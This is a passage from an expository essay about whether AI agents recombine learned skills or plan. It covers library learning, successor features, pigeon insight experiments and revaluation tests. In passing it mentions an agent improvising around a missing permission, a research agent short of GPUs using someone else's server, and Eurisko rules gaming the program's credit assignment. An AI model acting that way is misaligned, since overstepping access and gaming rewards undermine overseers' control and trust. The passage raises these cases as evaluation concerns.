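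A growing library can also make some solutions harder to find. In the example, adding "fetch" to the four original options raises the number of ten-step sequences from about a million to about 9.8 million, which is more than the agent can try. A ten-step solution that never uses "fetch" is therefore harder to find than before, although a neural network that learns when "fetch" is useful would reduce this problem. *Open Ended Dreamer* (Glanois, Sudhakaran and colleagues, 2023) reports a related effect in a version of DreamCoder that builds towers of blocks. Library learning helped the program keep producing new towers, but it strongly biased the search and may have made the towers less diverse. Primitives that entered the library early had a lasting influence. The vocabulary a system has built so far can therefore make some behaviors less likely without ruling any out.

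### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang argue that current AI systems search within a vocabulary that someone else supplied. The vocabulary gap, in their terms, is the difficulty of inventing and keeping new primitives. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new primitive is worth keeping when its value may appear only in later work. They rank systems on four levels, with ordinary AI assistants on the first and systems that improve their answers using a fixed test on the second. They put DreamCoder on the third because it adds to its vocabulary, but people choose its tasks and its measure of success. In their view, no current system clearly reaches the fourth, where a system would revise both its vocabulary and its standards.

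They also give a test for whether a new primitive $\pi$ is worth having. Let $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search with budget $B$ can find using vocabulary $\mathcal{L}$, or infinity if it finds none. Adding $\pi$ gives a larger vocabulary $\mathcal{L}'$. The primitive must repay the cost of its own definition over a family of tasks $F$,

$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f),$$

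and it must make some tasks solvable within the budget that weren't before. "Fetch" does both. (Strictly, the right-hand side is infinite if even one task was unsolvable before, so the comparison is only informative for tasks that were solvable both before and after.)

A primitive can pass this test without the system having decided to invent it, and neural networks form features during training that seem to pass. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112. The network first memorized its training examples. After much more training on the same examples, it learned a method that also worked on pairs it had never seen. It represented the numbers as positions on circles, using sines and cosines, and added them by combining rotations. The training data contained only symbols and answers, with no circles or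 waves.

Cao and Yang accept that models form concepts during training, but say the models inherit them from the data. "Inherit" describes the circles poorly, although the structure of the task does explain why they were useful. Still, the training algorithm added this feature without the network detecting a need for it. That matters for whether AI can do open-ended science by itself, but much less for whether an existing list of a model's features is still complete.

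The answer to their thought experiment is less clear than they suggest. They ask whether a model never trained on mathematics would form the concept of number after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people, and say that no current system does this. In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder found units that responded most strongly to particular numbers of dots in a network trained only to classify objects in photographs. But two years later, other researchers found similar units in networks with random weights, so the units may not come from training. The units also represent number only approximately, as infants do, so by Carey's standard they aren't the concept of exactly five.

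The lack of a verifier for new concepts is harder to dismiss. Lean's kernel accepted the Riemann proof, but that doesn't show whether any definition in it will help with other theorems. Letting a system judge its own work is risky. In Lenat's later program Eurisko, which revised its own rules of thumb, some rules survived by exploiting the way the program gave credit. People don't have a reliable verifier for new concepts either. Cao and Yang acknowledge that science copes by having many researchers pursue ideas that don't yet look useful.

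### Fixed weights and continued training

Once a model's weights are fixed, the same input always produces the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, and the model can't acquire new internal features. It can still respond to an input unlike any it has seen and use a new term that a user defines in the prompt, but it has to represent that term with the features it already has.

An agent can still accumulate new primitives outside its weights. If it writes a useful function and saves it, it can later call that function in one step. Cao and Yang point out that a saved function remains after a conversation ends, while an abstraction the model forms only within that conversation is lost. Anyone judging an agent with a memory should therefore count its saved notes and programs as part of its vocabulary. Two copies of the same model may have very different vocabularies after six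 months of separate work.

If training continues, the learned representation can change, so a behavior is new only relative to the representation at a particular time $t$, written $\varphi_t$. Suppose an agent improvises a way around a missing permission, and its developers then train it on a record of that run. The behavior may have been new relative to $\varphi_t$, but afterward it belongs to the training data and may even become a single unit. Cao and Yang recommend deliberately training a model on its most useful inventions so that it no longer has to look them up.

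An evaluator should therefore record which version of the model they judged and what the agent had saved at the time. Even if they find that this month's version doesn't distinguish life-support servers from others, a version with another month of training might.

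## When recombination and planning give the same behavior

A complete list of a model's skills and saved programs doesn't explain why the model used them in a particular order. The four-skill agent could have carried out any of 256 runs, and some selection step picked push-climb-take-open. That run could be both recombined and planned, like the moves of Shah's minimax player.

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to distinguish such claims in his book *Vision* (1982). He argued that people can explain an information-processing system at three levels: what the system computes and why (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical machinery that carries out the steps (the implementational level). In one of his examples, any cash register adds up prices, but one may store the numbers in decimal and another in binary, and engineers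 could build either from gears or from chips.

A record of what an agent does in every situation, for every goal, describes the agent at the computational level. Saying that the agent plans is a claim about its algorithm. An agent can recombine what it has learned by planning or by many other algorithms, so recombination is an alternative to planning only if the word means joining learned pieces by habit or association.

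### Selection without planning

One such algorithm is chaining by familiar cues. Each situation triggers the response that was paired with it in training, and that response produces the next cue. The agent sees a crate on the floor and pushes it. Once the crate is against the wall, the agent climbs it. From the top, the agent sees a key and takes it, and when it is next to a door with the key, it opens the door. The agent gets through the door even though it did not represent the open door as a goal when it started pushing.

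An agent could also ignore the room and copy frequent pairings. Suppose that in training, pushing was most often followed by climbing, climbing by taking, and taking by opening. An agent that always picks the most common next skill will then produce the same run once it has pushed. It needs only a table of 16 counts, one for each ordered pair of skills.

A planner in this room might predict where each of the 256 runs leads and choose the one that opens the door. This run alone isn't enough to tell the three agents apart. But they behave the same partly by luck, because the cues in this room come in a useful order. In some problems, though, a method for combining learned behaviors provably matches an ideal planner across a family of goals.

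### Blending in linearly solvable problems

Suppose an agent has learned the best behavior for each of two goals and must now pursue a mixture of them. Adding the two solutions usually fails. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, trace this to the equation that defines optimal behavior. It takes a maximum over the available actions at every step, so solutions don't add, because the maximum of a sum is generally not the sum of the maxima.

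*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes a class of control problems in which the maximum over actions disappears. In each state $x$, the agent chooses the probabilities $u(x'|x)$ of moving to each next state $x'$, rather than choosing from a list of actions. If it does nothing, the next state follows the passive dynamics $p(x'|x)$, which might be a random walk. Each step has a state cost $q(x)$ plus a control cost, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $u$ and $p$, which grows as $u$ departs from $p$. The episode stops at a terminal state, which has a final cost $g$.

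Let $v(x)$ be the lowest expected total cost from $x$, and define the desirability of a state as $z(x) = e^{-v(x)}$, so cheap states are highly desirable. The best choice of $u(x'|x)$ is then proportional to $p(x'|x)\,z(x')$, and desirability satisfies

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)} \sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\, z(x').$$

This equation is linear, so any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. Todorov used this in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* to build optimal behavior for new goals. If the new final cost satisfies $e^{-g} = \sum_k w_k e^{-g_k}$ at every terminal state, then $z = \sum_k w_k z_k$ everywhere. The optimal behavior at state $x$ is a mixture of the learned behaviors in which behavior $k$ has weight $w_k z_k(x) / \sum_j w_j z_j(x)$, so the mixture changes from state to state.

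A corridor of three cells with an exit at each end is small enough to check by hand. By default, the agent steps left or right with equal probability, and there is no penalty for being in a cell. It has learned one behavior for leaving by the left exit and one for leaving by the right, each with a prohibitive penalty for using the wrong exit. For the left-exit behavior, desirability falls evenly from 1 at the left exit to 0 at the right exit, so it is 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in the three cells. For the right-exit behavior, it is 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

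Now suppose the left exit is free and the right exit costs about 1.1, which makes the right exit's desirability $e^{-1.1} \approx 1/3$. The weights are 1 for the left-exit behavior and 1/3 for the right-exit behavior. In the middle cell, the new desirability is $1/2 + 1/3 \times 1/2 = 2/3$. The left-exit behavior supplies 1/2 of that 2/3, so it gets three-quarters of the mixture. From the middle, it steps left with probability 3/4, and the right-exit behavior steps left with probability 1/4. The blended agent therefore steps left with probability

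$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{5}{8}.$$

A planner that had never seen either goal could solve the equation from scratch and find desirabilities of 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2 in the three cells. It would then step left from the middle with probability $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{5}{6} \div \frac{2}{3} = \frac{5}{8}$. The two agents have the same action probabilities in every cell.

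More elaborate blends can look like decision-making. Todorov mixed the controllers that move a simulated arm to two different targets. The blended controller takes the hand to one target or the other depending on where the hand starts, and can switch targets if something knocks it off course. Saxe and colleagues describe an arm that has learned to reach single points and, by blending these solutions, can reach optimally for any spot inside a rectangle without training on that task.

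The result holds only if the learned problems and the new one share their dynamics, their terminal states and the cost of each step, so only the final costs can differ. The blend also applies to exponentiated costs, so it suits goals like "either exit will do, but preferably the left", whereas averaging the two original final costs would give both exits a prohibitively high cost. Todorov's most significant restriction on the class of problems is that control and random noise must be able to cause the same transitions. A robot doesn't qualify if an outside force can push it in a direction its motors can't.

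### Re-scoring learned policies for a new goal

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method for ordinary problems in which an agent chooses from a list of actions. It assumes that everything the agent might care about can be described by a few reward features, which are measurable amounts such as food and water collected, not the internal features of a network. A goal is a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$, one for each feature. When an animal goes from hungry to thirsty, only the weights change.

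For each learned policy $\pi$, the agent stores how much of every feature it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. These totals are the successor features,

$$\mathbf{F}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{f}_1 + \gamma\, \mathbf{f}_2 + \gamma^2\, \mathbf{f}_3 + \cdots\right],$$

where $\mathbf{f}_t$ lists the features the agent collects on step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. When the goal changes, the agent multiplies the stored totals by the new weights, and $\mathbf{F}^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{w}$ is what the old policy would earn under the new goal. It doesn't have to try the policy again.

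The agent then selects its action by generalized policy improvement. It scores each action under every learned policy and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(s) = \arg\max_a\, \max_i\; \mathbf{F}^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{w}.$$

It does the same in the next state, so it may use one learned policy for the first step and another for the second.

Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy does at least as well as the best learned policy from any state, apart from errors in the stored predictions. If no score is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, then

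$$Q^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s,a) \geq \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is what the agent really earns by taking $a$ and then following $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, scoring errors of up to 0.01 can cost it at most 0.2.

A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. If the learned policies are optimal for goals $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_n$, then the loss on a new goal $\mathbf{w}$ is at most

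$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(f_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_j \rVert + \epsilon\right),$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector a step can produce. The agent is sure to do nearly as well as an ideal planner if it has already learned a goal close enough to the new one.

On a series of 250 navigation tasks, the method collected more than twice as much reward on average as an earlier technique for reusing policies. A simulated robot arm that trained on 4 of 12 targets also improved on the other 8.

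If planning means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences with a goal, this is planning. The successor features predict the consequences, and the weights specify the goal. The agent is also only recombining policies it has learned. Barreto and colleagues write that the method corresponds "in some sense" to planning at a higher level of abstraction. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) uses "planning" more narrowly, for reasoning over state transitions to synthesize new behaviors, and contrasts it with a search that only selects among stored behaviors. That contrast is clear if the agent picks one stored policy at the outset and keeps to it, but less clear if the agent can switch at every step, because it can then take a route that none of its policies would have taken.

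### Three corridors

A small example shows how the method finds such a route and how it can miss one. The agent starts where three corridors meet. Item A is two steps to the left and has features (1, 0). Item B is three steps to the right and has features (0, 1). Item C is up the third corridor and has features (0.8, 0.8). The episode ends when the agent reaches an item. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward on step $n$ is multiplied by $0.9^{n-1}$.

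The agent has learned two policies. The A-seeker maximizes the first feature. From the start, it can earn 0.9 by going to A, but only $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ by going to C if C is two steps away, or 0.648 if C is three steps away. The B-seeker maximizes the second feature and can earn $0.9^2 = 0.81$ by going to B, which is also more than it would earn by going to C at either distance. So neither policy goes to C from the start.

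The new goal is (1, 1), so A and B are each worth 1 and C is worth 1.6. The agent has three possible first steps and two policies it could follow afterward, which gives six scores. The distance to C affects only the scores for going up.

| First step | If the A-seeker takes over | If the B-seeker takes over | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Reaches A on step 2: 0.9 | Reaches B on step 5: 0.656 | 0.9 |
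| Right | Reaches A on step 4: 0.729 | Reaches B on step 3: 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Up, with C two steps away | Reaches A on step 4: 0.729 | Reaches C on step 2: 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Up, with C three steps away | Reaches A on step 4: 0.729 | Reaches B on step 5: 0.656 | 0.729 |

Suppose first that C is two steps away. After one step up, C is the next cell and would earn the B-seeker 0.8, while B is now four steps away and would earn it only $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The B-seeker would therefore continue to C, even though it would never have entered that corridor by itself. The A-seeker would turn back, because A would earn it 0.81. Under the new goal, reaching C on the second step earns $1.6 \times 0.9 = 1.44$, so the agent goes up. When it scores its options again, going up earns 1.6 and turning back earns at most 0.81, so it continues to C and earns the full 1.44, which is the most any planner could earn.

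If C is three steps away, it is still two steps away after the agent's first step up. From there, C would earn the B-seeker $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, just less than the 0.729 from B. Both learned policies would now turn back, so the highest score for going up is 0.729, and the agent goes left. When it is one step from A, going on scores 1 and turning back scores at most 0.81, so it ends at A with 0.9. Going to C would have earned $1.6 \times 0.9^2 = 1.296$, so the agent earns 31% less than it could have.

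The agent considers one free step followed by a learned policy, so it finds C only if some learned policy would finish the trip from there. A tiny difference in C's features can determine whether one would. If they were 0.82 instead of 0.8, C would earn the B-seeker 0.738 after the first step, the B-seeker would carry on, and the combined policy would find C from three steps away. An agent that considered two free steps followed by a learned policy would find C even with the features at 0.8. The number of free steps is one way to picture the spectrum Gillen described between memorized actions and full reasoning.

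The example may also be a useful analogy for the research agent that runs short of GPUs. It may be enough that one of the agent's learned habits would carry on once it had found someone else's server, even if none of them leads there from "finish the project". These theorems don't show that language models choose actions this way, though.

The theorem about losses is much too weak to have predicted any of this. The longest feature vector, C's, has length about 1.13, and the new goal is at distance 1 from each learned goal. The loss bound is therefore $20 \times 1.13 \approx 22.6$, although no outcome is worth more than 1.6. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the agent would need to have learned a goal within about 0.004 of the new one.

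Adding the two policies' values, which Saxe and colleagues warn about, does even worse. From the start, going left has a value of 0.9 for the A-seeker's goal and 0.656 for the B-seeker's, a total of 1.556, which is more than going right (1.539) or up (at most 1.449). One step to the left, taking A has a total value of 1, because the episode would end without B. Turning back has a total value of $0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539$, so the agent turns back, goes left again and repeats this forever, earning nothing. The sum is too high because it counts both A and B, and the agent can collect only one of them.

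In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019) tested both approaches on tasks of this shape, using policies with some randomness. Two regions were worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third, shared region was worth (0.75, 0.75). When both features counted equally, neither approach took a simulated point to the shared region. Hunt and colleagues then averaged the values and subtracted a learned correction for how much the two policies would disagree later on. In principle this recovers the optimal behavior for any mixture of the two goals, and it took the point to the shared region. With a simulated four-legged body, however, generalized policy improvement almost always reached the shared region without a correction.

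### When a set of policies covers every goal

The agent with C three steps away would have succeeded if it had also learned a policy that goes to C. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, give a general condition for having learned enough. The agent's policies must include a convex coverage set, which contains, for every goal whose weights are zero or more and add up to 1, at least one policy that earns the most reward possible from the agent's usual starting points. (Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) count as the same goal.)

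If the learned policies form a convex coverage set, generalized policy improvement produces an optimal policy for every goal in the family. This is because the set contains an optimal policy for each goal, and the combined policy earns at least as much as every policy in the set.

In the harder version of the example, the goal is a pair of weights $(w, 1-w)$. Going to A earns $0.9w$, going to B earns $0.81(1-w)$, and going to C earns 0.648 whatever the weights are. A is best when $w$ is at least 0.72, and B is best when $w$ is at most 0.2. C is best in between, so the A-seeker and B-seeker leave 52% of the range of $w$ uncovered. Adding a policy that goes to C covers the rest.

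Alegre and colleagues also give an algorithm for choosing which goal to learn next. It tests the goals where the best learned policies tie, because an earlier theorem shows that the largest shortfall is always at one of these ties or at the edge of the family. The A-seeker and B-seeker tie at $w \approx 0.474$, where each earns 0.426. Training on that goal produces a policy that goes to C and earns 0.648. The new ties are at 0.2 and 0.72, where no policy does better, so the algorithm stops with a complete set. With only the first two policies, the agent could therefore have lost at most $0.648 - 0.426 = 0.222$ on any goal in the family. This bound is far more informative than the earlier one, but calculating it requires knowing about C.

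Coverage is sufficient but not necessary. When C is two steps away, combining the A-seeker and B-seeker produces optimal behavior for every goal in the family, even though neither goes to C from the start. Alegre and colleagues needed only three learned policies to recover every policy in the full coverage set in a standard test problem where a submarine collects treasure under a time penalty. An evaluator who lists what each learned policy does from its usual starting point can therefore seriously underestimate what the combination will do.

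### Where the match ends

The guarantee requires accurate predictions, an unchanged environment, and a goal that the reward features can express. If these conditions hold and the policies cover the family of goals, a recombining agent earns exactly as much reward as a perfect planner. If there is only one best route, it also takes the same actions. In Todorov's problems, the optimal action probabilities are unique, so the agent's probabilities also match the planner's.

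Some goals can't be expressed in the available features. Suppose only items with both features are worth anything, so C is worth 0.8 and A and B are worth nothing. No pair of weights gives these values, because weights that make A and B worthless make C worthless too. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extended the guarantee to such cases by adding a penalty for the gap between the true goal and an expressible one. The closest expressible goal weights both features equally, at about 0.31. An agent that has learned to go to C will still go there with these weights, so its behavior can match a planner's even where the theorem no longer ensures it.

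Recombination and planning can behave differently when the environment changes, because successor features record what each policy leads to in the environment where the agent learned them. If someone puts a wall in front of C, the stored totals still include C's features, and the agent will head for C until it learns new totals. A planner that sees the wall and updates its map will go to A, but one with an outdated map will make the same mistake as the recombining agent.

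An agent that fails to match a perfect planner may therefore still be planning. A planner that looks only two steps ahead would find A but miss C, which is three steps away, and it would also end up with 0.9.

### Same behavior, different computation

Todorov's problems show that identical behavior reveals little about the algorithm that produced it. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* describes several ways to compute desirability, and all of them give 2/3 for the middle cell in the corridor with two exits.

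- An agent with a map can solve the linear equations for all three cells at once.
- An agent that can simulate random walks can average the desirability of the exits where they end. Half the walks from the middle reach each exit, so the average is $\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$.
- An agent without a map can wander about and, after each step, adjust its estimate for the cell it left toward its estimate for the cell it entered. With enough experience, its estimate for the middle approaches 2/3.
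- An agent that has already learned to leave by each exit can blend the two solutions.

The first two agents plan by any ordinary definition. The third has built up a habit, and the fourth recombines. All four step left from the middle with probability 5/8 (the second and third only approximately, unless they have unlimited samples), so we can't tell from their behavior in this corridor under this goal which algorithm each one uses.

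When the exit costs change, the first agent solves its equations again, the second averages the new exit values, and the fourth changes its two weights. The third keeps stepping left with probability 5/8 until it has gathered new experience. Changing the exit costs therefore distinguishes the habit from the other three. It can't distinguish recombination from planning, because with only two exits, some blend of the two learned solutions is optimal for any pair of costs. Opening a third exit in the middle of the corridor would distinguish them, since neither stored solution accounts for it.

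## Designing a test on which the two explanations differ

A third exit in the corridor would distinguish recombination from planning because we know what each algorithm would do there. Nobody knows the algorithm inside a trained network, so a tester has to propose candidates and work out what each would do in the test. The tester should do this before seeing any results, because an explanation that is open to later adjustment can be made to fit any result.

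1. State each explanation together with the representation it uses. "It recombines learned skills" is too vague. The tester has to say which skills, what triggers each one, and which situations count as the same.
2. Find a case where the explanations predict different behavior.
3. Match the training histories, so that the options in the test earned equal rewards in training and past reward alone predicts no preference.
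4. Run controls to check that the system can carry out each part, can tell the options apart and knows what they do.
5. Compare how probable each explanation made the result.

Two pigeon experiments, almost thirty years apart, show why each step is needed.

### Eleven pigeons, a box and a banana

In 1917, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported that a chimpanzee, unable to reach a hanging banana, paced for several minutes and then suddenly moved a crate, jumped up from it and tore the banana down. Köhler credited such solutions to insight, but he knew little about his chimpanzees' earlier experience with boxes. In *'Insight' in the pigeon* (1984), Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues repeated the problem with pigeons, whose relevant experience they could control. Pigeons don't normally push objects toward targets or climb on objects to reach something.

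The researchers taught each bird two skills separately. The bird learned to push a small cardboard box toward a green spot at the edge of the chamber, with no banana present. It also learned to climb onto a box fixed to the floor and peck a toy banana hanging above it. The researchers also left each bird alone with the banana until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. They never rewarded a bird for pushing the box toward the banana.

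For the test, the experimenters hung the banana out of reach, 41 cm above the floor, and put the box somewhere else. The first three birds stretched toward the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then they rather suddenly began pushing the box toward the banana, correcting its course. They stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, report solution times of under two minutes.

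| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 4 | All solved it (one took 24 minutes, 20 of them under bright filming lights) |
| Both skills, but still inclined to fly at the banana | 1 | Solved it in about 7 minutes |
| Pecking the banana, but no climbing | 2 | Neither solved it |
| Climbing and pecking, but no pushing | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
| Climbing and pecking, and pushing in no particular direction | 2 | Both pushed the box around aimlessly, and one solved it after more than 14 minutes |

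The birds with incomplete training served as controls, and their results suggest that an efficient solution required both climbing and directed pushing. Those results don't explain how a bird combined the two. Epstein and colleagues called the performance "genuinely novel" but explained it without planning, through a process they called automatic chaining. In their account, when reaching for the banana fails, the bird turns to the box, and facing the box triggers pushing. Once the box is under the banana, the bird sees the arrangement that has always triggered climbing.

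Epstein and colleagues' account doesn't fully explain why the birds pushed toward the banana after learning to push toward a green spot. Birds that had learned to push but not to peck the banana didn't push toward it until they learned to peck it. So the banana's association with food mattered, but the researchers were still investigating how.

A model can also recombine skills in ways other than chaining. *Deep reinforcement learning to study combinatorial expansion of a behavior repertoire* (Makino, 2023) describes a model that solves a new task by combining skills it already has and making them more variable. A tester therefore has to specify which form of recombination the test compares with planning.

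A pigeon that foresaw what moving the box would achieve would have behaved just like Epstein's birds. Both explanations predict success with one box, so success is not evidence for one over the other.

### Two boxes with the same history

Cook and Fowler wanted a problem on which a planning pigeon and a chaining pigeon would behave differently. They first repeated the single-box test with two birds. One pushed the box all over the arena for 20 minutes without solving the problem, apparently because it had learned to push until food appeared. After they retrained it to push the box onto a dot and wait there for two seconds, it solved the problem in 128 seconds and moved the box only 27 cm. Every push brought the box closer to the banana. The other bird took 166 seconds, and 86% of its pushes brought the box closer.

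They then built two blue boxes of the same size. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel sticking out of the top and blunt metal knobs around the rim so that a bird couldn't stand on it. Two birds, one of them from the first experiment, learned to push each box to the dot for the same reward. In the test, both boxes stood equally far from the banana. A bird that understood what it needed a box for should have ignored the one with the funnel, but a bird that was only chaining should have pushed both, since both had earned it food.

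| Bird and test | Flat box moved | Funnel box moved | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced bird, first test | 108 cm | 138 cm | Not solved in about 10 minutes |
| Experienced bird, second test | 335 cm | 237 cm | Not solved in about 10 minutes |
| New bird, first test | 597 cm | Pushed aside early on | 214 seconds |
| New bird, second test | 183 cm | 302 cm | 262 seconds |
| New bird, third test | 103 cm | 64 cm | 57 seconds |

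In its first test, the new bird mostly moved the flat box, as a planner would, but along a long, wandering path. In the other four tests combined, the birds moved the flat box 729 cm and the funnel box 741 cm.

Two controls make this more informative. The new bird solved the problem in 24 seconds when it had only the flat box, so it could do the task. It was also choosing the funnel box by the end of one session when Cook and Fowler rewarded it only for moving that box, so it could tell the two boxes apart.

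Cook and Fowler conclude that the birds probably chained learned behaviors and that having two equally rewarded boxes disrupted the chain. Their evidence is thin, though. It comes from five tests of two birds. (A third bird hardly touched either box, and they never confirmed that it could solve the single-box problem.)

A more basic problem is that the birds had practiced climbing only on other boxes. They could see that the blue boxes were different, but they had never learned which one would support a bird. A planner without that knowledge would also have pushed both. Cook and Fowler accept that practice on the flat box might have helped, and say that the need for such practice is part of their point. But the birds would have earned extra food with the flat box during that practice, so their histories with the two boxes would no longer have matched.

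Testers can avoid this conflict by letting the subject see what each option does without rewarding it for either. This is easier with an AI system than with a pigeon, because the tester can record everything the system experiences and make identical copies of it.

### Changing rewards and changing routes

Another way to make the predictions differ is to change the task after training. In a revaluation test, the experimenter changes a goal's value or an action's outcome, then checks whether behavior changes without retraining. Shah's reversed tic-tac-toe is one example. Changing the goal isn't always enough, though. In the corridor with two exits, changing the penalty for each exit couldn't distinguish recombination from planning.

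Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people with both kinds of change. In their first experiment, people watched two sequences of pictures, A1, A2, A3 and B1, B2, B3. The first sequence ended with a payment of, say, 10 and the second with a payment of 1. After learning this, people saw only the later parts, starting from A2 or B2. In some games the final payments had been swapped, and in others the links had been swapped, so that A2 now led to B3 and B2 led to A3. People then said whether they would rather start from A1 or B1, neither of which they had seen since the change.

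B1 is now the better start in both cases, but whether a learner can work this out depends on what it has stored.

| What the learner stores | After the payments swap | After the links swap |
|---|---|---|
| A total value for each picture | Prefers A1 | Prefers A1 |
| Which pictures eventually follow each picture, plus the payments | Prefers B1 | Prefers A1 |
| Single links, plus the payments | Prefers B1 | Prefers B1 |

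The learner in the first row still stores a value of 10 for A1, because nothing has happened at A1 to change it. The second row is the successor representation, which stores expected future visits to each state. Like successor features, it adapts to new rewards but not to new links. The learner in the third row is a planner that follows the links from A1 when it has to choose, so it adapts to either change.

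The results from the 58 people in this experiment fell between the second and third rows. Their preferences shifted most after a change in payments, less after a change in links, and far less still when nothing had changed. In a second experiment, 88 people chose their own routes through the rooms of a castle. The odds that they switched to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after a change in payments as after a change in links, and about ten times as high after a change in links as with no change. A mixture of successor representation and planning fitted these results better than either did alone.

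A planner that learned new links more slowly than new payments might produce the same pattern. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, which moves its estimate of a payment 90% of the way to each new observation but its estimate of a link only 30% of the way. After three observations, it would have learned 99.9% of a change in payment but only $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$ of a change in links.

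Momennejad and colleagues included a condition for which the two explanations make different predictions. They put a large new payment in a final room that people had previously had reason to avoid, so people should now turn the other way in the middle of the castle. No links between rooms had changed, so a planner that was slow only with changed links should have done well. A successor representation should have done badly, because it records where the person's old choices led. People switched about as often as they did after a change in links, which supports the idea that they stored predictions.

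*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally taken success with both kinds of change as a measure of planning. But a learner can also replay its memories between the change and the test and update its stored values. It can then pass the test by looking up a value. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigates this possibility in people. A language model with fixed weights can't make such updates between prompts unless it saves notes.

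### Revaluation tests for AI agents

In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the goals of language-model agents in a text-based household game. They found 812 pairs of goals for which the room, the history and the available actions were identical but the right actions differed. An agent that responded only to the situation would choose the same action for both goals, so it would get at least one wrong.

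A small model trained to imitate successful games got both goals right in only 19.5% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random choice. In more than half of its errors, it chose the action that was right for the other goal. Guo and colleagues then trained the model to rank the same actions under different goals. These errors fell to 6.4% of its decisions, and its success rate in unfamiliar games rose from 60% to 92%.

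This is good evidence that the retrained model takes the goal into account, but weaker evidence that it plans, because a habit can depend on a goal as well as on a room. Training on many goals may have given the model something like Shah's table with a second column for the goal. The unfamiliar games make a simple table unlikely, but they don't rule out general habits such as "if the cup has to be clean, go to the sink".

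*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a revaluation test to distinguish two theories of compulsive behavior. The tester trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then makes the outcome they were working for worthless and checks which copies keep pursuing it. If long practice creates habits that override goals, only the copy with long training should continue, and it should still know which action produces which outcome. If the agent is simply bad at pursuing goals, both copies should continue, and both should know little about the outcomes. Schulz and Scheuber state these predictions before running the experiment. They also warn that behavior alone is weak evidence for either theory, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways.

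Unlike pigeons, language models may have read about the test. To address this problem, Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing the trained model with a "told copy", an untrained copy that gets a description of the training in its prompt. If the told copy behaves the same way, the result could come from reading alone. They examined 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or put them into similar states, and found that none of those on text-trained models included a test that ruled out this explanation.

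In an earlier experiment, the same researchers matched training histories more closely than anyone could with pigeons, using sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and got the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. Any difference within a pair must come from this one feature of training. But no copy was told about this feature instead of being trained with it, so the experiment can't show whether a description would have had the same effect.

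*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about how language models would handle changed links. It found that models mostly store relationships as separate pairs and combine them when a question requires it. Altering some of the stored information gave the models false memories, which changed their answers in predictable ways. A model that works like this should do better with swapped links than a successor representation would, because one corrected link affects every route that uses it. However, the study tested reasoning about relationships, and a model might not use the same method to choose actions.

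How a system was trained doesn't settle the matter either. People often assume that model-free reinforcement learning, which doesn't involve learning a model of the environment, produces only habits. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way to find food and avoid predators. In arenas they had never seen, the agents explored in widening loops and later took direct routes back to places they remembered. This looks like planning, but a general habit of returning to good places might also produce it. A tester should therefore write down what each explanation predicts for the next change.

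### A task that needs a withheld combination

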